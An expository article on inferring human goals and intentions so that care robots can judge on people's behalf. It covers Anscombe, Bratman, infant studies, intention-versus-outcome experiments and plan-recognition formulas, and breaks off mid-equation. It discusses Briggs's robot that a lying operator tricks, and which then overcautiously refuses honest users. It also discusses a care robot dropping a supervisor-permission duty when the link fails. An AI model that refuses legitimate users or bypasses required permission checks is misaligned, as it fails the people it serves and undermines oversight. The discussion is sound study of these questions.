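# Understanding human goals and intentions as a condition for robots' judgements on people's behalf

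## What does it mean to understand what another person is trying to do?

Understanding what another person is trying to do means working out, from their movements, words and surroundings, what they want to achieve and how. People's movements can look much the same whether they are helping, making a mistake or stealing. Psychologists treat this understanding as part of *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict or explain actions. Children acquire it early and mostly without being taught. Giving robots this ability is an engineering problem, which becomes pressing once a robot has to make judgements on somebody's behalf, such as whether to fetch an object, refuse a request or call a relative.

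Suppose a home-care robot is in the kitchen of an elderly woman who takes several medicines a day. Early one evening, a visitor opens a cabinet, takes out her pill box and turns towards the door. The robot's camera would record the same few seconds whether he was bringing her the evening dose, getting rid of pills he had noticed were out of date, or taking them for himself.

### One movement, several descriptions

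A camera records a man's *movement* as his arm rises, his fingers close and a box leaves a shelf. The movement is part of an *action* only if he is doing something. If he had slipped and knocked the box down with his elbow, it would still have left the shelf, but nobody would have taken it. His *goal* is the state of affairs he acts to bring about. His *intention* is the plan he has committed himself to, which includes both the goal and his chosen means. His *motive* is his reason for having that goal. All of this depends on his *beliefs*, any of which may be false.

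| What he is doing | Goal | Intention | A possible motive | A belief behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing the evening dose | She has had tonight's pills | Carry the box to her chair and hand her the pills | Affection, or a wage | She has not had them yet |
| Removing expired pills | No out-of-date pills in the house | Take the box to a pharmacy | Worry about her safety | The date on the label has passed |
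| Taking the pills for himself | He has the pills | Leave with the box before she notices | Pain, addiction or money | Nobody counts them |

Lawyers rely on the distinction between intention and motive. Güver (2024), in *The Unity of Motive*, discusses the English case of Inglis, in which a mother, distraught at her son's coma, injected him with a lethal dose of heroin. She intended to kill him, and her motive was compassion. The court convicted her of murder and gave her compassion no weight in deciding that she was guilty. Legal theorists disagree about how to draw the distinction. Some hold that intention determines what an act was and motive explains why the person did it, while others hold that a motive is a further intention. A care robot can often help without settling this dispute, because a visitor who brings a patient's medicine needs the same glass of water whether she acts out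 of love or hopes for an inheritance.

It can't so easily leave alone the question of what the man is doing, because that question has several true answers at once. The philosopher Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagined a man working the handle of a pump. He is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, refilling a house's supply and, since someone has poisoned the water, poisoning the people who live there. He may also be casting an odd shadow on a rock. Anscombe's way of finding which descriptions he intends is to ask him "Why?" Why is he moving his arm? To pump. Why pump? To fill the tank. Each answer redescribes the same action by its purpose, and the answers form a chain from the arm to the end. Where he replies that he didn't know he was doing that, the action is not intentional under that description. Oedipus, to take the example in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe,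 Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), strikes a man intentionally and strikes his father unintentionally, with a single blow. (If the pumping man knows about the poison and merely doesn't care, the case gets harder, and it needs a test of its own.)

So the visitor may be emptying a shelf, fetching the evening dose and leaving the woman without her morning heart tablets all at the same time, and intend only to fetch the dose. Anscombe thought that he knows this without having to watch himself, but the robot has to watch him or ask. Asking helps, but even an honest answer could be mistaken. In *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, Speaks (2004) objects to Anscombe's account on the grounds that self-deceived people have false beliefs about why they act.

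The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* describes another of her examples, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. A robot that only logs events is like the detective. Suppose the visitor means to remove the expired pills but picks up the wrong box. The log, "he removed her current medicine", would be accurate, but anyone who inferred his intention from it would be wrong.

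Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, began with intentions about the future, whereas Anscombe began with action already under way. In his view, people settle in advance what they will do, and an intention is typically part of such a plan. That makes it more than a strong desire. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, even though he knows he can't do both. Intending both would be irrational, because a plan that nobody could carry out can't coordinate action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) adds further features from Bratman's later work: people tend to keep an intention without reopening the question, they reason from it to the means, and they start with a partial plan and fill it in as circumstances change.

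An intention is worth inferring because it involves commitment. If the visitor would merely like the woman to have her pills, the robot can predict little about what he will do in the next minute. If he has committed to giving them to her, the robot can expect him to look for a glass, head for her chair and not the front door, and try again if he opens the wrong compartment. A passing wish to pocket some painkillers may lead to nothing, and a robot that mistook it for a plan would accuse a man of something he had decided against.

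Bratman argues that a person can do something intentionally without having intended exactly that. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The machines are linked so that he cannot hit both, but he aims at both to improve his chances of hitting one. When he hits one, he surely does so intentionally. But he was trying just as hard to hit the other, so if he intended to hit the first, he also intended to hit the second, and he knew he couldn't fulfil both intentions. Critics go further and ask why an intentional act needs any intention behind it if intentions are plans. A visitor who straightens the boxes on a shelf on impulse acts on purpose but has planned very little. A robot that looks for a plan behind every action will sometimes infer one that the person doesn't have.

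### What infants and toddlers can do

Developmental psychology offers a useful benchmark for machines because infants cannot yet explain themselves or follow an explanation. In 1998 Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching for and grasping one of two toys. Once they were used to this, she swapped the toys' positions. The hand then reached either to the old place for the other toy or to the new place for the same toy. Infants tend to look longer at what they did not expect. At six and nine months they looked longer when the hand took the other toy, even though it followed the familiar path. They did not show this pattern when an inanimate object moved in place of the hand. They had apparently connected the hand with the toy rather than the place. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, cautions that the result doesn't show that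 infants saw the reach as done *in order to* get the toy. They might only have been distinguishing one end state from another.

György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues tested whether infants expect others to pursue a goal in a sensible way. *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, by Gergely, describes the work to an audience of roboticists. Twelve-month-olds watched an animation in which a small circle reached a large one by jumping over a block between them. The experimenters then removed the block and showed two versions. In one, the small circle made the same jump over empty space. In the other, it went straight across, which the infants had not seen before. The infants looked longer at the familiar jump. A control group had seen the same jumps with the block behind the small circle, where it was not in the way, and those infants looked equally at both versions. The first group,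 then, had come to expect the circle to take a sensible route. Csibra reports the same result in nine-month-olds.

Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, call this way of seeing things the teleological stance. An infant who takes it relates an action, an end state and the constraints of the situation, and treats the action as goal-directed only if it is an efficient way to reach the end state under those constraints. Given two of the three, the infant can work out the other. In one animation, a big ball chases a small one, detours around a gap too narrow for the big ball, and follows the small ball off the screen. Twelve-month-olds watched this without seeing a catch. When the experimenters then showed the rest of the scene, in which the small ball stopped, the infants looked longer if the big ball went past it than if it stopped alongside. They had inferred a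 goal from an unfinished action. The pill-box robot has the same task, since it sees a man, a box and a kitchen and has to infer what the man is trying to do. Gergely and Csibra think one-year-olds do this without attributing beliefs or desires, though other psychologists credit infants of that age with at least some grasp of mental states.

The same sense of what is reasonable shapes what infants copy. Gergely and colleagues had a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, most 14-month-olds later used their own foreheads. When she had been holding a blanket around herself with both hands, only a minority did, and the rest used their hands. By contrast, Gergely quotes two roboticists who wrote in 2002 that the robots of the day responded to observable behaviour without understanding its intent.

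A harder test is whether children can use their understanding of what someone is trying to do. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested this with 24 toddlers aged 18 months. They designed ten tasks in which a man the children had just met ran into a problem. In one, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it. In another, he walked into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full of magazines. Each task had a matched control in which much the same thing happened but caused no problem. For example, he threw the marker down on purpose, or bumped the doors while lifting the magazines onto the top of the cabinet. Each child saw five tasks with the problem and five without, so each comparison was between two groups of 12 children.

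In six of the ten tasks, the children did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man needed it. Twenty-two of the 24 helped at least once, and 84% of the helping came within the first ten seconds, before he had looked at them or spoken. The most important evidence comes from the controls, where the toddlers picked up a marker far more often when the man had dropped it than when he had thrown it, though it lay on the floor in both cases. The four tasks that showed no difference are harder to interpret, because a child who doesn't help may lack either the will to help or a grasp of the goal. Three young chimpanzees raised by humans helped reliably only when a person was reaching for something. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes a goal easier to recognise. According to Warneken (2009), children begin to help in this way at about 14 months.

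### Three accounts of how people do it

According to what psychologists call theory-theory, people understand others through something like a causal theory of minds, in which what a person sees shapes her beliefs, and her beliefs and desires together lead to her actions. Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi (2025), in *A Review of Theory of Mind and Robotics*, describe two small models of this kind that researchers compared with children's answers. Both are networks of causes and effects with probabilities attached. In one, a person's beliefs depend only on the state of the world. In the other, they also depend on what the person was able to see, so they can be wrong. A machine built this way needs a causal model, either written by programmers or learned from data, and has to keep track of who has seen what. For example, if a robot in the kitchen knows that a nurse gave the evening dose of medicine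 at five and that a visitor arrived at six, it can recognise that the visitor means well but is about to give a double dose.

According to simulation theory, people understand others mostly without a theory of how minds work. They imagine themselves in the other person's position, consider what they would do there, and attribute the result to that person. A robot would do this by running its own planner from the other person's situation, using that person's knowledge instead of its own. This is harder for a robot than for a human, who has a body and appetites similar to the other person's. A care robot has never been in pain or wanted a painkiller, so its designers would have to supply the desires that make stealing one understandable. More generally, Csibra and Gergely argue in *'Obsessed with goals'* that inferring a goal from an action is an inverse problem that no mechanism, including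 simulation, can solve without further assumptions.

In a 1987 book, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described the intentional stance, which is a strategy for predicting behaviour more than a claim about what happens in the predictor's head. The predictor treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. The strategy works on a chess computer as well as on a neighbour, and the predictor doesn't need to know how either works inside. Csibra presents the infants' teleological stance as a close relative that leaves out mental states. A machine would need a list of candidate goals, a description of the situation and a standard for what counts as a sensible way to reach each goal. The standard is the weak point, because people don't always act sensibly by it. If a resident with dementia hides her pill box in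 the oven, she is not taking an efficient route to any goal on the robot's list, and the robot will either settle on the wrong goal or find none.

### Help, refuse, warn or report, intervene

A robot *helps* when it adds its effort to a goal that somebody already has, for example by filling a glass or holding a cabinet door. Warneken and Tomasello note that a helper has to know something about the goal and the obstacle to it. The helper seldom needs to know the person's motive. Wrong guesses usually do little harm, since a visitor can just say that he doesn't want any water, but a robot can also help a thief by finding the box he is looking for.

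To *refuse* is to withhold that effort when someone asks for it. Suppose the cabinet has a lock and the visitor asks the robot for the key. The robot has to estimate what he will do next with less evidence, because he hasn't done anything yet. If the robot wrongly refuses, the woman may miss her dose, but the visitor can still ask her for the key himself.

*Warning* and *reporting* change what people know. A warning goes to someone in the situation. For example, the robot tells the visitor that the woman had her pills at five, or tells the woman that he has the box. A report goes to someone outside the situation, such as a daughter, a nurse or the police. Anscombe's point that one action can have many descriptions matters here. "He took the pill box" and "he stole the pill box" can describe the same few seconds, but "stole" implies an intention, and blame depends largely on intention. A robot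 that can't tell whether he stole the box can still report that he took it.

To *intervene* is to act against what a person is doing, by locking the cabinet, blocking the door or taking the box out of his hand. The robot then puts its own interpretation of what the man is doing above his, often within seconds, and he can't refuse the intervention as he could refuse an offer of help. But some interventions hardly depend on his intention. If the woman is about to swallow a second dose that would harm her, the robot has the same reason to stop it whether the man holding the box is malicious or only mistaken. His intention matters mainly for what the robot should do afterwards.

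## Why is it not enough for a robot to see what happened?

A camera in the kitchen can record that a pill box left a cabinet, when it left and whose hand it was in. Several researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral judgement into computers, think a robot needs more than this before it judges anyone. Their case comes down to a short argument:

1. To judge an act, a robot has to classify it, for example as theft, help or an accident.
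2. The right classification often depends on the goal or intention behind the act.
3. So a robot that can't infer goals and intentions will often misclassify acts, and misjudge them as a result.

Judging usually involves classifying. Rules, including laws, apply to kinds of act, so a robot can't use a rule against stealing until it can tell which of the acts it sees are stealing. Young and Saxe (2011) give the example of a hunter who fires at a bird and hits his hunting partner. People generally forgive him, and the legal penalties are minimal. If he aims at his partner, he has done wrong and deserves punishment, both in the judgement of ordinary people and under the law. A camera pointed at the partner would record the same injury in both cases.

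A robot can sometimes put the classification off until later, as when it has to stop the resident from swallowing a harmful second dose.

### How people weigh intention against outcome

The evidence that classification depends on intention comes mainly from experiments that vary what a person meant separately from what happened. Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction*, gave people short stories in four versions, which Cushman (2015), in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*, illustrates with poison and sugar. If a woman serves sugar believing it is sugar, there is no harm. If she serves poison believing it is sugar, the harm is accidental. If she serves sugar believing it is poison, it is attempted harm, and if she serves poison knowing it is poison, it is successful harm. Readers condemned attempted harm even though nobody got hurt. In brain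 scans, the right temporoparietal junction responded most strongly to these stories. Earlier research had linked this region to thinking about other people's beliefs.

In *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2016), 27 students in Beijing read 40 stories from Young's research and rated each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). The average ratings were 5.9 for no harm, 3.5 for accidental harm, 2.3 for attempted harm and 1.3 for successful harm. The students therefore judged someone who tried to hurt another person and failed more harshly than someone who hurt another person by accident. A harmful outcome still lowered the rating, by 2.4 points for a well-meaning person and by 1.0 for a malicious one, who was already near the bottom of the scale. Another 28 students rated how much praise helpers deserved, and in those ratings the effects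 of intention and outcome were independent of each other. Good intentions raised the average from 3.3 to 5.3, and good outcomes raised it from 3.6 to 5.0.

Stories like these tend to combine belief and desire, since a woman who serves what she believes is poison presumably wants to do harm. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) varied the two separately. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. The story has eight versions, which differ in whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand or only to join the pieces, whether she thinks the heat will travel along the metal, and whether her partner gets burned or happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote eight such sets of stories. Volunteers on a website each answered one question about the stories they read, with 160 people per question. The table gives the share of the variation in their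 average ratings that each factor explained.

| Question | Belief that harm would follow | Desire for harm | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| How permissible was it? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the person deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The exact percentages depend on how starkly the stories differ, and a woman who plainly wants to burn her partner's hand is a stark case, so the pattern is more informative. Whether harm occurred made almost no difference to how wrong people thought the act was, but it considerably affected blame and punishment. In Cushman's opening example, two men drive home drunk in Massachusetts, and one hits a tree while the other hits a child. Their behaviour seems equally wrong, yet the first can expect a $250 fine and the second at least two and a half years in prison.

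Belief mattered most in the table, so the argument needs to cover beliefs as well as goals and intentions. Cushman points out that feeding a guest a cake you believe is poisoned is wrong even if you don't wish to harm her. Merely hoping the cake is poisoned, without believing it, doesn't make serving it wrong. Similarly, in the kitchen example, a visitor who brings the resident a second evening dose because he thinks she missed the first has made a mistake. If he knows the second dose will hurt her and brings it because she begged him to, most people would judge him harshly, even though his goal of giving her the pills she wants is kind. A robot that could recognise only his goal would treat the two visits alike.

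Young children also judge by intention, though psychologists disagree about how early. Jean Piaget found that younger children thought a child who broke 15 cups by accident was naughtier than a disobedient child who broke one. Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin (2018), in *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, suspected that reading the stories aloud contributed to such results, so they staged a live puppet show instead. A duck struggles to open a box with a toy inside. One rabbit tries to help lift the lid, another jumps on the lid to keep it shut, and either may fail. In two experiments with 195 three- and four-year-olds, both age groups said that the rabbit with the better intention was nicer and that the other should get in trouble, whether or not the duck got its toy. The three-year-olds were less consistent, particularly when the harmful intention was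 ambiguous.

In a review in *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) put the change later. In the studies they cover, three-year-olds often blame people as much for accidental harm as for deliberate harm. At four or five, children become less likely to call an accident naughty, but they still base punishment on outcomes until about seven, a lag that Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) documented. The two sets of findings may be compatible, because the puppet show included no accidents. The rabbit that failed to help didn't cause the duck's disappointment, so children could ignore the outcome without excusing anyone for causing it.

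The stories in these experiments told the adults plainly what each person believed and wanted, an advantage a robot lacks. The adults' ratings are good evidence that people use this knowledge once they have it, but not evidence about whether a robot could get it by watching.

### A perfect reasoner with the wrong facts

Briggs argues in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012) that a robot with a flawless moral reasoner could still behave badly, because the reasoner depends on something else to turn what the robot senses into facts it can use. Earlier designs assumed that those facts, such as whether a soldier is surrendering, were already available. To isolate the problem, Briggs imagines a robot in a room full of towers built from soda cans. Its only ethical rule is not to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. One of the towers, a red one, belongs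 to someone who isn't there.

The robot refuses when the operator tells it to knock down the red tower. He then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, and it drives through the cans because it has no rule connecting "go straight" with a falling tower. A programmer can add that rule, but then needs others for a red tower hidden behind a green one, or a green one that would topple into the red. This is a version of the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out which facts and consequences bear on a decision. The robot misses something that matters if it has too few rules, but too many leave it stuck calculating all the ways someone might be tricking it.

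The operator then starts to lie. If the robot accepts whatever he says, he can get it to knock over the red tower by telling it that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. If it trusts its own sensors over his word, he can still succeed by saying that the owner has given him the tower. Briggs's next version stops believing anyone who gives it a forbidden order. This makes it very hard to fool, but it soon exasperates its users because it won't listen to an explanation even from someone who has merely mixed up two towers. The robot needs to distinguish a deliberate breach from a mistake. Briggs says that to do so, it has to know whether the operator knows the rule, whether he realises that his command will bring the tower down, and whether he still wants it done.

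These are thought experiments, and they don't all support that conclusion equally well. An ownership register would expose the lie about the gift, so the robot wouldn't need to understand the liar. The muddled user supports the conclusion better. He and the vandal give the same order about the same tower under the same rule, so only what they know and want can distinguish them. A care robot with Briggs's suspicious design would permanently shut out a visitor who had once picked up the wrong box.

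*When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) considers the sentence "Sharon took a t-shirt out of the store without paying." About three-quarters of people judge that she did this intentionally. If they then learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, the remaining doubt disappears, because the need is her reason for taking it. If they learn instead that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, they have good grounds to change their minds. A camera at the shop door would show only that she left with the shirt without paying. A robot that relied on the camera and followed the majority's judgement would wrongly conclude that every customer who forgot had stolen on purpose.

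Bello and Bringsjord (2013), in *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Philosophers have not agreed on what free will is or what makes something a person, and Bello and Bringsjord don't expect them to. They also don't expect a machine that always does the right thing and can explain itself in terms people understand. So they start from how people actually make moral judgements, and build on a computer model of mindreading (also called theory of mind). They test it in one case study of people's intuitions about the self and causal responsibility, and describe the results as initial. But their reason for wanting mindreading doesn't depend on those results. If a robot tells a daughter that it locked the cabinet to keep her brother out, she will want to know what it thought he was doing.

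### When the outcome is enough

A smoke alarm responds to burnt toast, a faulty heater and arson in the same way, and it doesn't need to understand anyone's intentions to be useful. Similarly, under the legal rule of *strict liability*, people are responsible for a result whatever they intended or foresaw. Kupfer and colleagues' examples include breach of contract, driving while intoxicated and keeping dangerous animals. Many American and British jurisdictions once didn't hold owners liable for a dog's first bite, on the assumption that they couldn't have known the dog was dangerous, but many have since changed this rule. Lawmakers defend strict liability partly because mental states are hard to prove, and partly because it puts the burden of care on whoever can best prevent the harm. Both reasons seem to apply to robots, which are poor at proving what anyone was thinking.

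Ordinary people don't find these rules strange. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, describe research in which American adults with no legal training ignored intentions when judging speeding, but not when judging reckless driving. Americans also tend to think that accident victims should get compensation whether or not anyone meant the harm.

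A designer could give the care robot a simple rule, such as telling the nurse whenever the pill box leaves the kitchen. That would often be better than a shaky guess about the visitor's intentions. The rule works because it makes sense for the nurse to phone the house whether the visitor is a thief or a helper. A smoke alarm works for the same reason, since people should leave a burning house no matter who lit the fire. Such a rule is not enough when different intentions call for different responses. If the alarm also had to decide whether to call the police about a man holding a match, it would need to determine what he meant to do with it.

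A more troubling objection is that the experiments may describe only some people's morality. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, took a set of stories to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale ones of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers. In the theft story, for example, a man took somebody else's bag, either on purpose or because he mistook it for his own. In some versions the story gave him a motive, or a reason not to do it, without mentioning his intention. Overall, a deliberate or motivated act had five times the odds of a judgement one step harsher on a five-point scale. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning a well and only 1.5 for breaking a food taboo. (Kupfer and colleagues doubt that taboos are special in this way. They cite newer studies in which intent mattered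 as much for disgusting acts as for harmful ones, once both kinds of story gave the same information about it.)

Intent had its largest effects in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine, and no significant overall effect among the Himba or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The societies differed most on the theft story, which is the kind of case the pill-box robot faces. If a team in California tuned a robot to its members' sense of fairness, it might be building in a local custom.

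Barrett and Saxe, who both worked on the earlier research, argue that people's judgements in the 2016 data depended much more on which act they were judging in which society than on any general regard for intentions. The results therefore don't sort societies into those that care about minds and those that don't. Barrett and Saxe also reinterpret the saying, found in some Pacific communities, that nobody can know another person's mind. Among the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea, it seems to go with greater vigilance about lying, and parents mention deceit to their children more often than North American parents do.

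Fieldwork in Madagascar shows that how much intention matters can depend on the kind of act. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that villagers expect incest to bring failed crops and dead children even if the couple didn't know they were related. Innocent relatives then have to help pay for the rituals that put things right. Yet the same villagers distinguish sharply between stumbling over a neighbour's bucket and kicking it over. The person who broke the bucket has to replace it in both cases, but an apology is enough to settle an accident, while a kick leads to a fight and a hearing before the village assembly, which may order a further payment.

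The cross-cultural evidence shows that intention does not carry the same weight everywhere, but robots still need to understand it if it often matters. In all ten societies, people excused a man who struck someone in self-defence, or because the person was blocking his way to a fire he wanted to put out. A robot could recognise some of these cases from the attacker's knife or the smoke, but it would still have to connect the blow with what the man was trying to achieve.

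Kupfer and colleagues propose that people consider intentions and other mental states when the likely benefits, such as learning whom to trust, outweigh the effort and the social risks. For example, people under heavy mental load can still tell an accident from a deliberate act, but they judge the accident more harshly than they otherwise would. Criminal courts are more likely to require proof of a guilty mind when the penalty is prison than when it is a small fine.

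Part of this account would suit a robot. Its designers could let it act on outcomes alone when the response takes little effort and is easy to undo, but require evidence about intention before it accuses anybody. But the account explains how people behave, and some of that behaviour is unfair. Kupfer and colleagues also describe an American study in which strong partisans gave less weight to a good excuse when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side, and they expect people to look harder for excuses when a relative has done wrong. A robot that copied these habits would give the benefit of the doubt to the resident's nephew but not to her hired carer. Skipping the work of understanding someone also saves a person effort, while it saves a robot only a little computation and leaves the visitor to suffer from any mistake.

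Whether a judgement needs intention thus depends on what the robot has to settle:

| What the robot has to settle | Does the visitor's state of mind change the answer? |
|---|---|
| Has the pill box left the kitchen? | No |
| Is the resident about to take a harmful second dose? | No |
| Should he replace pills that he lost? | Usually not |
| Did he do something wrong? | Yes, and his beliefs may matter more than his wishes |
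| How much blame does he deserve? | Yes, together with what happened as a result |
| Should a report call it theft? | Yes |
| Should he have the key next time? | Yes, because his aims help to predict what he will do |

### What else a judgement needs

A robot that read intentions perfectly would still need to understand other things, including causation. In another of Cushman's experiments, Jenny tries to burn her partner, who lets go of the metal in time but then picks up a different hot piece and gets burned. People blamed and punished would-be wrongdoers like Jenny less in such stories than when nobody got hurt. Cushman's explanation is that people look for the cause of an injury, and when they find that it wasn't Jenny, they tend to excuse her. That may not be entirely fair, but it shows how heavily blame depends on who caused the harm. If the visitor hid the resident's pills out of spite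 and she then caught flu, a robot that considered only his malice and her illness would wrongly accuse him of making her ill.

A robot also needs to know the relevant norms. Malle and Scheutz treat a system of norms as the foundation of moral competence, since without one there is no violation for an intention to explain. Knowing the norms is hard because they change with the place, the time of day, and people's roles and relationships. A visiting nurse who removes expired medicines may be doing her job, while a neighbour who does the same with the same good intention may be overstepping. In 2015, Malle and Scheutz thought AI could already manage this if designers kept to a limited set of situations, and gave elderly home care as an example.

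The robot also needs to know who has permission. In the opening example, the goal of the visitor who takes the pills for himself is to have them. His goal would be the same if they were his own prescription and he had left them in her cabinet the day before. To tell the two cases apart, the robot has to know whose pills they are and whether their owner agreed. Briggs's operator lied about the same things when he claimed the red tower was a gift.

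In *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), Scheutz and Malle describe a care robot that understands what its patient wants but has two conflicting duties. The patient wakes in terrible pain and asks for medication, which the robot knows would be appropriate and harmless. However, the robot must get permission from a remote supervisor before it gives any medicine, and the wireless connection is down. It can't fulfil both its duty to relieve the pain and its duty not to give the drug without permission. Scheutz and Malle do want robots to represent people's means, ends and side effects, but understanding the patient better wouldn't resolve this conflict.

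One proposed way out relies on the principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Since the robot can't reach the supervisor, it may drop the duty to ask, give the drug, and record its reasoning to justify itself afterwards. This is humane, but anyone who wanted the drug badly enough could get it by unplugging the router. The robot would therefore have to ask why the connection had failed, which could require it to work out somebody's intention.

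Knowing what people want also doesn't settle what ought to be done. Briggs's robot should refuse a command when it has established that its operator knows the rule, sees what the command will do and wants it done regardless, which is also when it understands him best. A sincere belief that an act is right doesn't settle the question either. One of the stories that Barrett and colleagues took to their ten societies concerned a man who struck a weak person to toughen him up and honestly believed that this was praiseworthy. People in none of the ten treated his belief as an excuse. If the resident asks for a second dose because her hip hurts, her goal is clear, but the robot still has to establish whether the dose is safe and whether it may give it to her.

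## How can a machine work backwards from actions to a goal?

Planning starts with a goal and looks for actions that will reach it. A robot watching a visitor carry off a pill box has to do the reverse and work out the goal from the actions it can see, which may be only some of them. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since at least the early 1980s, under names such as *plan recognition*, *inverse planning* and *inverse reinforcement learning*. Most of their methods depend on the assumption that Gergely and Csibra found in one-year-olds, that people take sensible routes to what they want. The methods differ in what counts as sensible and in how much a designer must specify in advance.

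### Looking the plan up

The oldest approach relies on a *plan library*, a list of plans that people might follow in a given setting, with the steps of each. The machine searches the library for plans that contain the observed actions. A library for the kitchen might hold three plans. To give a dose, a person takes the box, fills a glass and goes to the resident. To dispose of old medicine, he takes the box, checks the date and leaves by the front door. To steal, he takes the box, hides it and leaves by the front door. All three plans fit when the visitor takes the box, but only the first fits if he then fills a glass.

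Kautz, who began this work with James Allen, developed a logical theory of how such a system should reason. The system can draw conclusions that hold under every plan that still fits the person's actions, without settling on one plan too early. For example, it can conclude that the box is about to leave the kitchen without identifying the reason. It can also handle someone who pursues two plans at once or uses one step for both.

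Kautz separates *intended* recognition, in which the person deliberately acts in a way that makes his intentions clear, from *keyhole* recognition, in which the observer can't assume that he does. Someone teaching a child to tie a shoelace exaggerates each movement, but a visitor fetching pills doesn't try to make his intentions clear to the robot, and a thief may even try to look like a helper.

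A library of plans can't recognise a plan that nobody has written down, and logic alone can't rank the plans that fit the observed actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, point out that the probabilistic versions need the probability of each action under each plan, either specified in advance or learned from a large set of recorded behaviour. There is no such set for pill thefts from this woman's kitchen, so the probabilities would have to be specified in advance.

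### Running a planner for each goal

*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) showed how to rank goals without a library of plans. A designer describes the possible actions, including what each one requires, what it changes and how much time or effort it takes. An ordinary planning program can then construct plans as needed. The method takes this description, the starting situation, the observed actions and a list of candidate goals, each with a *prior*, its probability before the evidence. It returns a *posterior* for each goal, its probability after the evidence.

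The planner runs twice for each goal. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in order, and the other finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. If including them makes the goal much more expensive to reach, someone with that goal probably wouldn't have done them. In symbols:

P(O | g) / P(not O | g) = exp(−β Δ)

Here O stands for the observed actions and g for the goal. P(O | g) is the probability of seeing those actions from a person with that goal. Δ is the lowest cost of a plan that includes the actions minus the lowest cost of a plan that doesn't. The exponential term, exp, shrinks quickly as Δ grows, and the positive number β sets how quickly.

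Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the method with an agent that moves across an 11-by-11 grid to E, one of six possible destinations. A straight step has a length of 1 and a diagonal step about 1.4. Their 2009 version assumed that people always take a shortest route. It would have ruled out all six destinations, including E, because the agent's path wasn't a shortest route to any of them. The newer version ranks the destinations instead. After six steps, the observed path makes the route to A about 3.2 longer, but the route to C only 0.8 longer. If β is 1, a person heading for A would behave like this 4% of the time and a person heading for C 30% of the time, so C is the better guess at that point. After step 11, E is clearly the most likely destination.

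They also tested the method on six simulated problems. In one, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With a planner that always finds an optimal plan, the true word was always among those rated most likely, even when the program received only a tenth of the actions. But six words, on average, tied as most likely. With all the actions, the average fell to 1.1. Each problem took between 20 and 35 minutes. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took less than a minute, but even with all the actions, the true word was not among the most likely in about a quarter of the problems. A simulated kitchen with three possible goals was easier. After a tenth of the actions, the true goal was among the most likely in 88% of the problems, and the quick planner achieved this in under two seconds. In every test the program received the actions as a list of names, whereas a robot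 would first have to identify a movement as "take the cup" from its camera images.

The method also takes a shortcut by comparing only the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't. Suppose someone has four equally efficient ways to reach a goal, and only one includes the observed actions. The formula gives those actions a probability of one half, when one quarter would be nearer the truth.

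### Weighing the goals step by step

*Bayesian inverse planning*, the approach of Baker and colleagues, applies the assumption of sensible behaviour to each action as it happens. It takes much the same inputs and also returns a posterior for every goal:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

P(g | actions) is the posterior of goal g and P(g) is its prior. Each remaining term is the probability that someone with goal g would choose action a in situation s, and the small numbers show which step it is. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The machine turns the results into probabilities by dividing each one by the total for all the goals.

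The machine still needs the probability of each action. A current version of the formula, from Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, is:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−β C)

C is the lowest cost of any plan for g that begins with action a. The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably the person chooses the best action. He chooses at random if β is 0 and almost always chooses the best action if β is very large.

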